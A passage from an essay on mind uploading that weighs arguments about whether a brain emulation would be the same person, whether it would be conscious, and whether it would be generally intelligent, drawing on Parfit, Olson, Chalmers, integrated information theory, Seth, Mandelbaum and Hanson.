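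Joseph Corabi and the philosopher Susan Schneider object to how Anna would get from her brain to the computer, as well as to the change of material. Physical objects follow unbroken paths through space and time, whereas Anna's path would stop at the scanner and start again in a data centre. According to Olson, they argue that uploading would leave a gap in her existence, and that material things cannot have gaps. Olson finds the argument hard to follow and suspects that gaps matter only because nothing in the object itself would carry it across the gap. The dismantled watch on the repairer's shelf supports that suspicion, since people accept a gap when the same parts come back. Technicians could also close the gap in time by starting the emulation the instant the brain stopped, but this would hardly reassure anyone who shared the worry. The worry seems to come mostly from the jump in space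 and the new material.

Wiley holds that a person has no location, so he calls this kind of objection a category error. He adds that people remain themselves when they are carried to another room while asleep, or when a virtual-reality headset makes them seem to be somewhere else. These examples show that survival doesn't require a continuous *feeling* of location. But the sleeper's body still followed an unbroken path, and Schneider's requirement is about that path.

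### Ruling out rivals

The usual repair to the psychological theory is Parfit's condition that nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person. This removes the contradiction but has implausible consequences. Anna survives if technicians run her scan once and ceases to exist if they run it twice, although the second run does nothing to the first. Even if the scan does her no physical harm, she ceases to exist once the emulation runs, because it and the woman who gets up from the scanner are both continuous with her. Olson imagines Martians secretly scanning his brain and running the result. Under this condition, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with his body and memories would finish the sentence without anyone noticing the change.

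Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view, published in 1981, has more sensible implications. On this view, the woman who gets up is Anna because she continues Anna more closely than any emulation does. If she dies in the scanner, the emulation is Anna instead. Nozick therefore rejects the fourth step of the duplication argument, because he thinks whether an emulation is Anna can depend on what happens to somebody else.

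The closest-continuer view needs a rule about timing. Suppose Anna dies an hour after the emulation starts. If the emulation becomes Anna at that point, it was somebody else for an hour and then became her because of a death in another room. If it doesn't, whether she survives depends on an hour's delay in the operating theatre. The view also gives an odd result when there are two equally good emulations and no original. Anna would have no closest continuer, so she would be dead, but if one emulation lost a few memories, the other would become her closest continuer and she would survive.

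Many facts depend on whether there are rivals, such as who is heir to a throne. Anyone who thinks "being Anna" works like a title can accept these results. Most people think their own survival is a different sort of fact, and for them the results count heavily against both views.

### Letting identity branch

Michael Cerullo and Wiley, who both work with organisations that promote emulation and brain preservation, defend a theory called branching identity. On this theory, every successor with the right psychological continuity carries Anna on, however many there are. Wiley avoids the contradiction by holding that identity runs only backwards in time. Each of the three can truly say "I was Anna", but none of them is either of the others. Wiley compares this to cell division, which leaves two cells of equal standing rather than an original and a copy. He thinks the question of which of the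 three Anna will become is badly formed.

Wiley also has a good argument against people who feel sure they would "stay behind" in the old body. Suppose the emulation wakes in a virtual room identical to the scanning room, while the original wears a headset that switches to a new scene halfway through. The original would feel transported, and the emulation would feel that nothing had happened. Neither could tell from experience which one they were. This undermines any objection based on how the procedure would feel, but not Olson's objection, which is based on matter.

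Wiley's relation is no longer identity in the usual sense. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, then Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain, but Wiley's relation holds in only one direction, and he acknowledges that it differs from mathematical identity. "The emulation was Anna" then seems to mean little more than that it has her psychology by a suitable causal route, which critics never denied. It also doesn't help Anna in the waiting room, who wants to know what will happen to her. Wiley advises people to choose a destructive scan if they want no successor to wake up disappointed in the old body. If animalists are right, the scan would kill these people, and no one else would be in a position to complain.

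Like Wiley, Mark Walker holds that a person is a type, and he reaches a similar result from that view. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, he applies it to legal and moral responsibility. The view is attractive because, if Anna had stolen something just before the scan, a theory on which none of her three successors is Anna would seem to let them all go free.

Olson supports the worry that a type could never wake up by arguing that a pattern can't change. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change and then have a different pattern. Wiley's version has a further difficulty because he defines the type as the pattern of a mind and its memories up to a given time. The emulations therefore become different types as soon as their experiences differ, but Anna also becomes a new type every time she learns something, even without uploading. Something else has to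 connect Monday's Anna with Tuesday's, and the obvious candidate is psychological continuity, which brings back the original problem with duplicates.

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading may be a different one, inspired by David Lewis's work. It holds that a person is made up of stages spread over time, as a railway line is made up of stretches of track. If the scan leads to three successors, there were three people all along, who shared every stage up to the scan, as three lines can share a track before they separate. There is no contradiction, because one thing never becomes three. But this means that the number of people in the waiting room before the scan depends on how many times technicians later run it.

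This theory also makes the difference between an original and a replica partly a matter of words. Olson gives the example of a scan of Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before his death. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to question about his work, because it would be cruel to question the man himself. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Olson considers this a serious problem, since originals and copies plainly differ. A defender of uploading can reply that the British society can't get a replica that isn't Wittgenstein. That reply is reasonable if a person is like a novel, where any accurate copy is the book, but strange if a person is more like a stone tablet, and the example doesn't settle which is the better comparison.

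### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit supports his view that identity isn't what matters in survival with a thought experiment. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and each resulting person has all the original's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, the patient would have survived, and the success of the other can hardly make the outcome a failure. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2019), quotes Parfit's summary, "Two does not equal zero." Yet the patient can't be two people, and there is no reason to pick one. Parfit concludes that the patient is neither of them, but that the prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the patient's relation to each contains everything worth caring about.

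Anyone who accepts this must also accept its consequences for cases where the original survives for a while. In one of Parfit's cases, a faulty teleporter leaves the traveller on Earth with a failing heart and a few days to live, while a replica starts life on Mars. Parfit holds that this prospect, too, is about as good as ordinary survival, but few people in the traveller's position would find that easy to believe.

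Olson imagines kidnappers who will scan his brain, run the emulation, and then torture either the emulation or the man with his body. They let him choose which beforehand. If the emulation had everything that matters in survival, a purely selfish person would be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the emulation, and he suspects that most people would agree.

Olson rejects the objection that the test is unfair because the original is still alive, and that an emulation might have what matters when no original is left. He thinks that what matters between two people cannot depend on whether a third exists. An emulation running beside a living original seems to lack what matters, so he infers that killing the original can't supply it. Parfit uses the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He starts with a single successor, who seems to have what matters, and infers that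 a second successor can't take it away. Choosing between them therefore depends on which starting judgement is more trustworthy. Olson's is probably more widely shared, but he admits he is not very confident about it.

### How much a second copy is worth

If copies can carry on a life, it also matters whether more copies are better. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious and keep the identity of the person scanned. In Kent's example, Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are healthy. Technicians can either emulate N of them once each or run Alice's life N times, identically, on isolated computers. If each life has value V, both plans are worth NV, but copying Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan.

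Kent distinguishes two reasons why almost nobody would choose to copy Alice. *Replication inferiority* is the view that repeating her life is worth less than giving N different people a life each. *Replication futility* is the stronger view that repeating it adds nothing at all. Futility is more plausible if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, because identical runs might then amount to a single set of experiences. Even counting runs is hard. If someone split every wire of a computer lengthwise, it isn't obvious whether one emulation or two would be running. Kent doesn't choose between the two views, but finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people.

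The argument extends to lives that differ in trivial ways, such as the shade of one pixel in the visual field. It does not extend to Anna's two emulations once they have met different people and formed different plans, so it does not justify deleting either one. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that supporters of uploading disagree about such deletions. Some believe that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose deletion would be a death. Others locate identity mainly in memories and might allow deletion as long as the memories persist elsewhere.

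### Recognition by other people

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that both sides overlook how far identity depends on society. In their main example, Tibetan Buddhists identify a child as the reincarnation of the last Dalai Lama, partly by whether he recognises his predecessor's possessions and friends. If there are rival claimants, the tradition can use a form of divination with balls of dough. The predecessor's disciples then raise the chosen child in the role, and he comes to think of himself as the same person. Bamford and Danaher use this belief, which they don't endorse, to show that a society can sustain one identity across several bodies without any technology.

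Bamford and Danaher also compare two men with severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan's family and friends helped him resume his old identity. The man known as Benjaman Kyle had nobody who could help him do this, so he had to build a new one. An emulation that woke a century after the scan might be in Kyle's position, even if its memories were accurate. They expect people to accept an emulation more readily if it looks and behaves like the original, starts without a long delay and changes only gradually.

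The theory works well for the roles and rights attached to a person. Someone would have to decide which of the three Annas owns the house and which is married to her husband, and metaphysics may not help much. The theory is less convincing about what Anna fears. If the scan ends her experience, her family's welcome for the emulation doesn't change that. The two authors disagree about how far to go. One holds that there are only beliefs about who someone is and no further truth. The other thinks this may leave something out, because a hermit who has lived alone since birth would still have some identity, though a poor one.

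### What the surveys found

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 54.23% accepted or leaned towards the view that "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" is death, 27.46% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.80% gave other answers, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. These figures cover 1,016 people and exclude 99 who skipped the question or did not know enough about it. The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 23% completed the survey. They randomly assigned the uploading question to about 300 people, and the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions.

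The result is less clearly a verdict on identity than it looks. In the same survey, 43.65% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, well above the share who thought uploading was survival. The teletransporter question, in which the traveller is still flesh and blood afterwards, split 35.24% for survival and 40.06% for death. Different numbers of people answered each question, so the comparison is rough, but an emulation did clearly worse than a rebuilt body. Doubts about whether a computer could be conscious probably explain much of the gap, because the question did not ask respondents to assume that it could. (PhilPapers also warns against comparing these results with those of the 2009 survey, which covered a different population.)

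People who work on preserving the dead for possible revival lean the other way. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners to take a survey in 2025, and 22 replied. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an optimal emulation of themselves would be revival with continuity of experience, five (23%) leaned against, and one was unsure. The researchers recruited through a conference and their own contacts, and they acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be optimistic about it. The sample is also small enough that one person changing sides would move the result by more than four points. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* comes closer to Parfit's question because it covers concern. It reports that 43% of respondents cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as about themselves today, a result it presents as baffling.

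A majority in one of these groups is weak evidence about whether Anna would survive. The philosophers' answers partly reflected their views on machine consciousness, while many of the practitioners had built careers on the hope of revival. No respondent had seen evidence that the others lacked, though new evidence might still turn up. Kent points out that before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact about fatherhood that many people care about, and a future science of consciousness might reveal one about personal identity.

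Opinion matters more directly if Bamford and Danaher are right, because collective belief would then help determine whether an emulation is Anna. But the relevant opinions would be those of her family, her employer and the courts. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the matter either. One of the practitioners told McKenzie and colleagues that a faithful emulation would keep the original person's attitude to emulation, so an enthusiast's would still be enthusiastic and a sceptic's would be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

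## The case that an emulation may have no conscious mind

People who argue over whether the emulation is Anna or a copy mostly assume that it is conscious. "Conscious" here means only that there is something it is like to be the emulation, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a stone. If the emulation has no experiences, Anna can't have survived as it, however well it tells her stories. Conscious experience is level 6b of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, and several theories of consciousness imply that an ordinary computer could not reach it.

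### Why functionalism favours emulation

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. Pain is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince, complain and want it to stop. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, thought that a machine would share our kind of mind if its states corresponded to the brain's in a way that preserved the functional relations between them. The machine could be made of electronic parts, cogs and wheels, or clerks with pencil and paper. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, applies Putnam's idea to emulation, and it fits well because an emulation's builders aim for this correspondence. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant relations are computational, so running the right program is enough to produce a mind.

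Two of the main scientific theories of consciousness are functionalist. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. According to higher-order theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. Neither process seems to require living cells. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who is sceptical of emulation, accepts in *Everything and More* (2022) that both theories are favourable to it.

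### Simulating a brain and causing a mind

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. By matching symbols, this person could give perfect answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything either. He thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that a machine would have to duplicate those causal powers, because simulating them would no more produce consciousness than simulating a storm makes things wet.

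The comparison works for storms because rain consists partly of water, but it fails for arithmetic because a simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* suggested. The comparison therefore cannot settle whether feeling is more like rain or more like addition.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a functionalist should require of a simulated brain. The states that correspond to the brain's must affect what happens inside the machine, and they must respond as the brain's would if someone interfered with them. It isn't enough that an observer can read the computer's memory as a list of voltages. A film of brain activity fails this test because altering one frame does not change the next, and a stored connectome fails because nothing happens in it.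 An ordinary computer running an emulation might pass or fail, depending on how it works inside.

If consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a machine that passes is as conscious as the brain. Kanai and Ma admit that this result follows almost immediately from their definitions, so it is no reason to accept the premise. Its value is that critics must now name the specific feature that a faithful emulation would lack.

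The philosopher Ned Block suggests a biological theory on which consciousness arises from signals passing back and forth between electrical and chemical form in the particular hardware that brains use. According to Mandelbaum, Block argues partly that nobody has any idea how seeing red could be the same thing as a pattern of neural activity (the explanatory gap), and that functionalists cannot explain why this puzzle exists. Mandelbaum doubts that this argument helps, since the biological theory seems to face the same puzzle.

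Block has better support from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row after the letters vanish, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could report only a few, and so that being conscious isn't the same as being available for report. Others dispute the inference. Even if it is right, it counts against global workspace theory more than against functionalism, because the extra letters might be conscious thanks to activity that stays within the visual system, which a faithful emulation would also reproduce.

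### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a different reason why an emulation might feel nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that, under IIT, consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a group of physical parts acts on itself as a whole, beyond what the parts would do separately. A group with a Φ of zero is just a collection of separate things and has no experience. Where groups overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

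In a feed-forward network, signals never return to parts they have already passed through, so Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, is zero. Yet a feed-forward network can implement any input-output function. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that an unconscious system could therefore reproduce any behaviour of a conscious one.

The same paper describes three machines, each made of three on-off units and so having eight overall states. Each machine moves to the next state in a cycle when the input is 1 and stays put when the input is 0. All three go through the same states in the same order and give the same outputs, but their units affect one another differently. According to IIT, they therefore differ in consciousness, and one of them isn't a single entity, because it splits into two smaller ones with very little integration.

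Each of these machines emulates the other two under Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, since their states and updates match one to one. IIT thus requires more than emulation in this sense. The states of the whole must follow one another correctly, and the right physical parts must also act on one another.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied IIT to a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, as nearly all computers do. They designed the computer on paper from simple on-off units and had it simulate another small system perfectly. According to IIT, the computer and the system it simulated were not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system did. The researchers conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons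 in a human brain, without reproducing human experience. The simulated neurons may be richly connected, but the processor and memory have much the same physical layout whether they are emulating Anna or calculating a payroll. The verdict might be different for hardware whose physical components affected one another as neurons do.

Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the relevant parts is itself an outsider's choice, because a combination of elements might better capture the machine's own organisation. They also question the rule that only one level of a system can be conscious. Without that rule, an emulation could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the chips were doing. They claim only that the conclusion about emulation depends on the rule, not that they have refuted it.

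Mitelut (2024) conjectures in *A theory of neural emulators* that conscious states depend on the pattern of neural activity and not on what causes it, which is almost the opposite of IIT. Electrical stimulation during awake brain surgery can produce emotions, images and even a desire to act, but these cases do not count against IIT because the stimulated brain's own causal structure is intact.

Confidence in the theory should be limited, because nobody has calculated Φ for a real brain or computer. It is also hard to see how an experiment could confirm that a brain is conscious and its functional equivalent is not, since both would answer every question the same way.

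### Consciousness as a property of living things

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives a broader argument from biology in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim to have disproved computational functionalism, but he thinks people accept it too easily because they see the brain as a computer, in which software is separate from hardware.

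The separation is hard to find in brains. The chemical messenger nitric oxide diffuses through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so signalling is mixed with cell maintenance. Seth therefore doubts the roadmap's assumption of scale separation, and he mentions new measures that may help test it.

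These examples are a serious problem for a model of the wiring alone, but less so for emulation in general. If modellers found that nitric oxide mattered, they could include it, though this would make the emulation more demanding. Seth accepts that computers can simulate any mechanism, at least approximately.

Seth's argument about staying alive would apply even to a very detailed emulation. A living cell continually rebuilds its own material and maintains its boundary. Seth thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and that this guessing probably evolved to keep the body alive. On this account, emotions involve guesses about the body's condition. He connects perception to the cell's self-maintenance through the free energy principle, a mathematical account in which living things persist by minimising a quantity that can be interpreted as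 prediction error. An emulation could model all of this, but the computer's existence wouldn't depend on it, and the chip would keep running even if a simulated neuron ran out of simulated glucose.

It remains unclear why feeling should require that kind of risk. The replies to Seth's article challenge different parts of his case. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks basing it on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Kleiner's objection seems the most damaging, because if a machine could have the properties that matter, Seth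 would need another reason to restrict consciousness to living things.

### Fading and dancing qualia

The best-known functionalist answer is the argument Chalmers uses to defend the assumption that Dave stays conscious while surgeons replace his brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance: if two systems have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, they have the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

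Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon duplicate of a conscious man feels nothing. A series of cases connects the man to the duplicate, each with slightly more silicon than the last and all with the same organisation. The man is watching basketball and enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms. Along the series, his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

If conscious experience vanished suddenly as a brain's neurons were swapped for silicon chips, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could eliminate a whole field of vision. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has such a break in it. If experience faded instead, someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see bright red uniforms as pale pink. Joe's organisation hasn't changed, so he would still sincerely insist that they are bright red. He would be attentive and rational,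 yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe sees red, and that the silicon duplicate is conscious too.

Searle had imagined that someone in Joe's position would realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in this person's head could support the horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thought.

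The fading argument shows at most that the duplicate feels something. To show that it feels the same, Chalmers imagines giving someone a silicon backup for up to a tenth of the brain, with a switch between the original tissue and the backup. If silicon made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again without the person noticing. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers once considered this the stronger argument but now prefers the fading one.

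Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. Someone who thinks silicon cannot support experience will say that Joe's introspection has broken down, and that having the same organisation doesn't show that he is healthy. People can be wrong about their experience, since some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's isn't. This answer has some force, but it relies on the idea of normal functioning that Block disputes.

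Mogensen's account avoids both sudden loss and fading. If an experience is simply a certain pattern of activity across a brain, then as silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. So it becomes unclear whether Joe has the original bright experience, and at no stage does he have a pale one instead. The account requires experiences to be brain-wide patterns and consciousness to have vague boundaries, so there may be no fact about whether Joe feels anything. That is hard to accept, but it is also hard to accept that a rational man could be wrong about everything he sees.

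Integrated information theorists reject organisational invariance itself. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) presents their small example systems as cases where function stays the same but the theory's measure of experience changes. On IIT, whether Joe stays conscious should depend on how the engineers build the chips. His experience might continue if every chip acts on its neighbours as the neuron it replaced did, but it probably ends if one central computer does the work of all the neurons.

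Chalmers extends the argument to a system much like a simple central processor. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one, then doubling up on the work and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one of them does everything. Chalmers thinks the system as a whole would still be conscious. IIT implies that the experience would be lost at some point while the reports of bright red uniforms continued. The loss could be abrupt, because a small change might alter which group of parts has the highest Φ. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement of neurons to criticise IIT on this point. Defenders of IIT have to accept that a person's experience could change completely without affecting what the person thinks or says about it.

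Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation. Philosophers including Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon parts could reproduce that organisation, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing influence how the brain works. Chalmers accepts that his principle doesn't apply where no such duplicate is possible. His argument therefore can't support the claim that an emulation is conscious if the emulation leaves out chemistry on which the brain's organisation depends.

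Shores recounts a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a surgeon replaces a brain layer by layer, removing each layer only after the patient confirms that nothing feels different. The patient's answer can't show whether consciousness has survived, because an accurate replacement would produce the same answer either way. For the same reason, a working emulation would be good evidence that silicon can do what brains do, but it wouldn't be evidence against Searle's view or IIT.

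### What Mandelbaum says the connectome leaves out

Mandelbaum challenges emulation by asking whether a copy of the connectome would have the original person's psychology, and whether it would be the same person. His challenge does not assume that the biological theory is true. He grants that every mental event is a physical event, and that a computer can compute what neurons do. He also does not rely on the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, because anyone able to copy a brain could also give it a simulated body and objects to handle.

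He argues that the connectome omits too much. It records the wiring but not neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and the many neuropeptides, or hormones such as testosterone, which affects aggression. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations within minutes, probably without altering a single connection, so the wiring alone can't determine a person's state of mind.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory, on which functionalism is wrong about consciousness. The other is what he calls subneural functionalism, on which mental states do depend on functional organisation, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below. He thinks this second option would be almost as damaging to emulation, which appealed because builders could copy a brain without understanding it. The finer the detail that matters, the more they would have to know and scan,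 and copying a brain molecule by molecule looks unfeasible.

The argument against relying on wiring alone is convincing. The second half is weaker, because needing more detail doesn't mean needing to understand the whole brain. A modeller could measure how serotonin changes a type of synapse without knowing how calm arises. Subneural functionalism is also hardly a change of position for the field, since some participants in the 2007 workshop already favoured modelling below the level of the neuron.

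Mandelbaum then argues that emulations without feeling might also fail to be intelligent. To be useful, they would have to act, and since nobody would have designed goals into them, they would need motives of their own. But wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires there may be no beliefs either, because on many theories a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Some psychologists and philosophers also think that believing something essentially involves feeling discomfort at evidence against it. If all this is right, an unfeeling emulation could perform calculations, but nobody would know how to direct it.

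### Hanson's reply and the rejoinder

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He agrees that nobody can tell whether an emulation would be conscious and that more detail means more work, but says people in the field have long known both points. He adds that almost everyone expected that wiring alone would not be enough.

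Hanson rejects the claim about motivation. He defines an emulation as a device with the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so an employer could select, train, reward and monitor it just like the human it came from. Employers don't know whether their staff's motives are real or fake, and armies don't know this about their soldiers, but it makes no economic difference if the work gets done.

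A commenter who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that Hanson was attacking a claim Mandelbaum had never made. On the commenter's reading, Mandelbaum does not describe an emulation that acts like a person and merely lacks feeling. He predicts that a copy of the connectome would *behave* differently, because it would lack the states that draw people towards some things and away from others. Mandelbaum does ask whether a connectome could be you if it were "a sickly sloth" while you were full of energy, and a sloth would be easy for an employer to spot. (The commenter thinks the argument probably fails anyway.)

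The commenter is right about that passage, but Hanson's reading also has some basis. When Mandelbaum discusses motivation, he supposes that biology matters only to felt experience and asks whether the wiring could capture the rest of the mind. Distinguishing between a model built from the connectome alone and a faithful emulation clarifies the dispute.

A connectome-only model would probably behave abnormally, for reasons that don't depend on a theory of consciousness. Dopamine and serotonin affect what people do as well as how they feel, so a model without their effects should lack much of the original's drive. It might well fail as a general intelligence, as Mandelbaum predicts. Hanson's reply doesn't apply here, because such a model doesn't meet his definition of an emulation. But modellers could in principle fix the model by adding the missing chemistry.

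A faithful emulation would already include whatever affects behaviour. It would pursue goals, avoid threats and change its plans when it learned something new. Even if we don't call its states desires because it feels nothing, they would still lead to the same actions, so Hanson is right that it could do the job. Seth largely agrees about intelligence, which he defines by what a system does. He allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation may be intelligent without being conscious.

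Seth also considers a more radical possibility, that some forms of intelligence depend on biological processes that no computer can reproduce well enough. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar version of biological naturalism, in which consciousness requires a sophistication of function or behaviour that familiar kinds of computer can't achieve. If so, nobody could build a faithful emulation on such a computer, and the failure would show in how the attempted emulation performed.

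Even if an emulation performs perfectly, the biological theories and IIT bear on whether the person survives. Mandelbaum thinks that what it is like to be someone has some bearing on who they are. If a faithful emulation of Anna felt nothing, it could still keep her job, remember her childhood and plan next year's holiday, but Anna would have no future experiences to look forward to.

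## The case that a human emulation is a general intelligence

An emulation could do Anna's job even if it felt nothing and even if she died in the scanner. People who hope that emulation will yield general intelligence therefore have less to prove than people who hope to survive by it. Their argument runs:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so through physical processes that a computer can calculate closely enough.
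3. A faithful emulation reproduces those processes, including the changes in synapses through which people learn.
4. Anything that reproduces them is generally intelligent.
5. So a faithful emulation of a human brain is generally intelligent, even if nobody understands how it thinks.

An early version of the argument appears in Moravec's (1989) *After Life*, in which a surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a program, layer by layer. The surgeon models the top layer, compares the model's signals with those of the living tissue, and adjusts the model until they almost match. If every layer passes this test, the finished program should think as well as the patient did. Moravec offered the transfer as a way for people to keep up with machine intelligence, not as a way to create it, since he expected conventional AI to do that by about 2030. The story also assumes that the surgeon already has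 a comprehensive understanding of the brain's architecture.

Sandberg and Bostrom dropped most of that requirement in 2008, when they proposed that a database of the brain's parts and their local rules would be enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls emulation "barefaced plagiarism" of nature and says it needs no fundamental theoretical breakthrough (reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, 2016). But in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he also expects a cruder technology to come first and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". The argument doesn't cover that case, since a model with small errors everywhere might be a slightly dull person or might be unable to hold a thought for more than a few seconds.

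### Which step each critic rejects

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the most careful version of this argument. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. He then sorts the critics by which of these claims they would have to deny.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas denies that the brain is a machine. In 1961 he argued from Gödel's theorem, which concerns what formal systems cannot prove, that human minds outdo any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is mechanical but thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. This is a fair defence of artificial intelligence in general, but it abandons emulation on an ordinary computer. The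 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that human thinking consists of following rules for manipulating symbols. His objection is weaker against emulation, because a simulation of neurons need not produce thought by following such rules.

Searle and Block accept that an emulation might behave exactly like a person but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he also avoids their objection by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. An emulation that behaved like a person would do the same work whether or not we called it intelligent. Mandelbaum's doubt about whether an unfeeling emulation would want anything also concerns the inference from behaviour to mind.

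The argument is weakest where it moves from what is possible in principle to what someone could build. Chalmers's case that people will be able to emulate a brain rests partly on the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any degree of accuracy. That shows only that a suitable program exists. Whether anyone could run such a program also depends on scale separation, which may not hold in the brain.

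### What the emulation inherits

A faithful emulation of Anna would be generally intelligent in the way Anna is. It would speak her languages, know her trade, and have her temper, and if she was bad at mental arithmetic, it would be too.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, go much further, writing that an emulation would have perfect memory from the start and would inevitably become superintelligent. The memory claim conflicts with their own assumption that the emulation is indistinguishable from the original brain, since human brains forget things. A computer could keep an exact record of the emulation's state at every moment, but storing that record wouldn't improve the emulation's own recall.

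Emulation doesn't inevitably lead to superintelligence either. Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent ones. A better learning algorithm may produce a more intelligent program, but beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more like the person it copies. Chalmers still expects emulations to help produce more intelligent systems, either by doing research at high speed or because people learn to modify them.

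Emulation is attractive because it doesn't require understanding how the brain works, but without that understanding, emulations would be hard to modify. Moravec imagines copies of one person having separate adventures and later merging their memories. Merging them would require knowing how a brain stores memories and how to add new ones to a network that already holds a lifetime of others. A builder who had copied the brain without understanding it would know neither. Until someone worked it out, two copies of the same person who had learned different things would have to teach each other by talking.

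### More workers and faster ones

Even without improving the emulated mind itself, people can copy it and run it faster, which they can't do with a brain. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of Anna at ten times human speed. Each copy does ten years of work in a calendar year, so together they do 10,000 person-years of work. Ten thousand copies at ordinary speed would do the same amount, and for about the same running cost if Hanson is right in *The Age of Em* (2016) that the hardware cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed.

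Speed is more useful than extra copies when each step of the work depends on the one before. If a problem needs eight years of one person's continuous thought, a copy running at ten times human speed can solve it in under ten months. Ten thousand copies at ordinary speed would still take eight years unless they found a way to divide the problem up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

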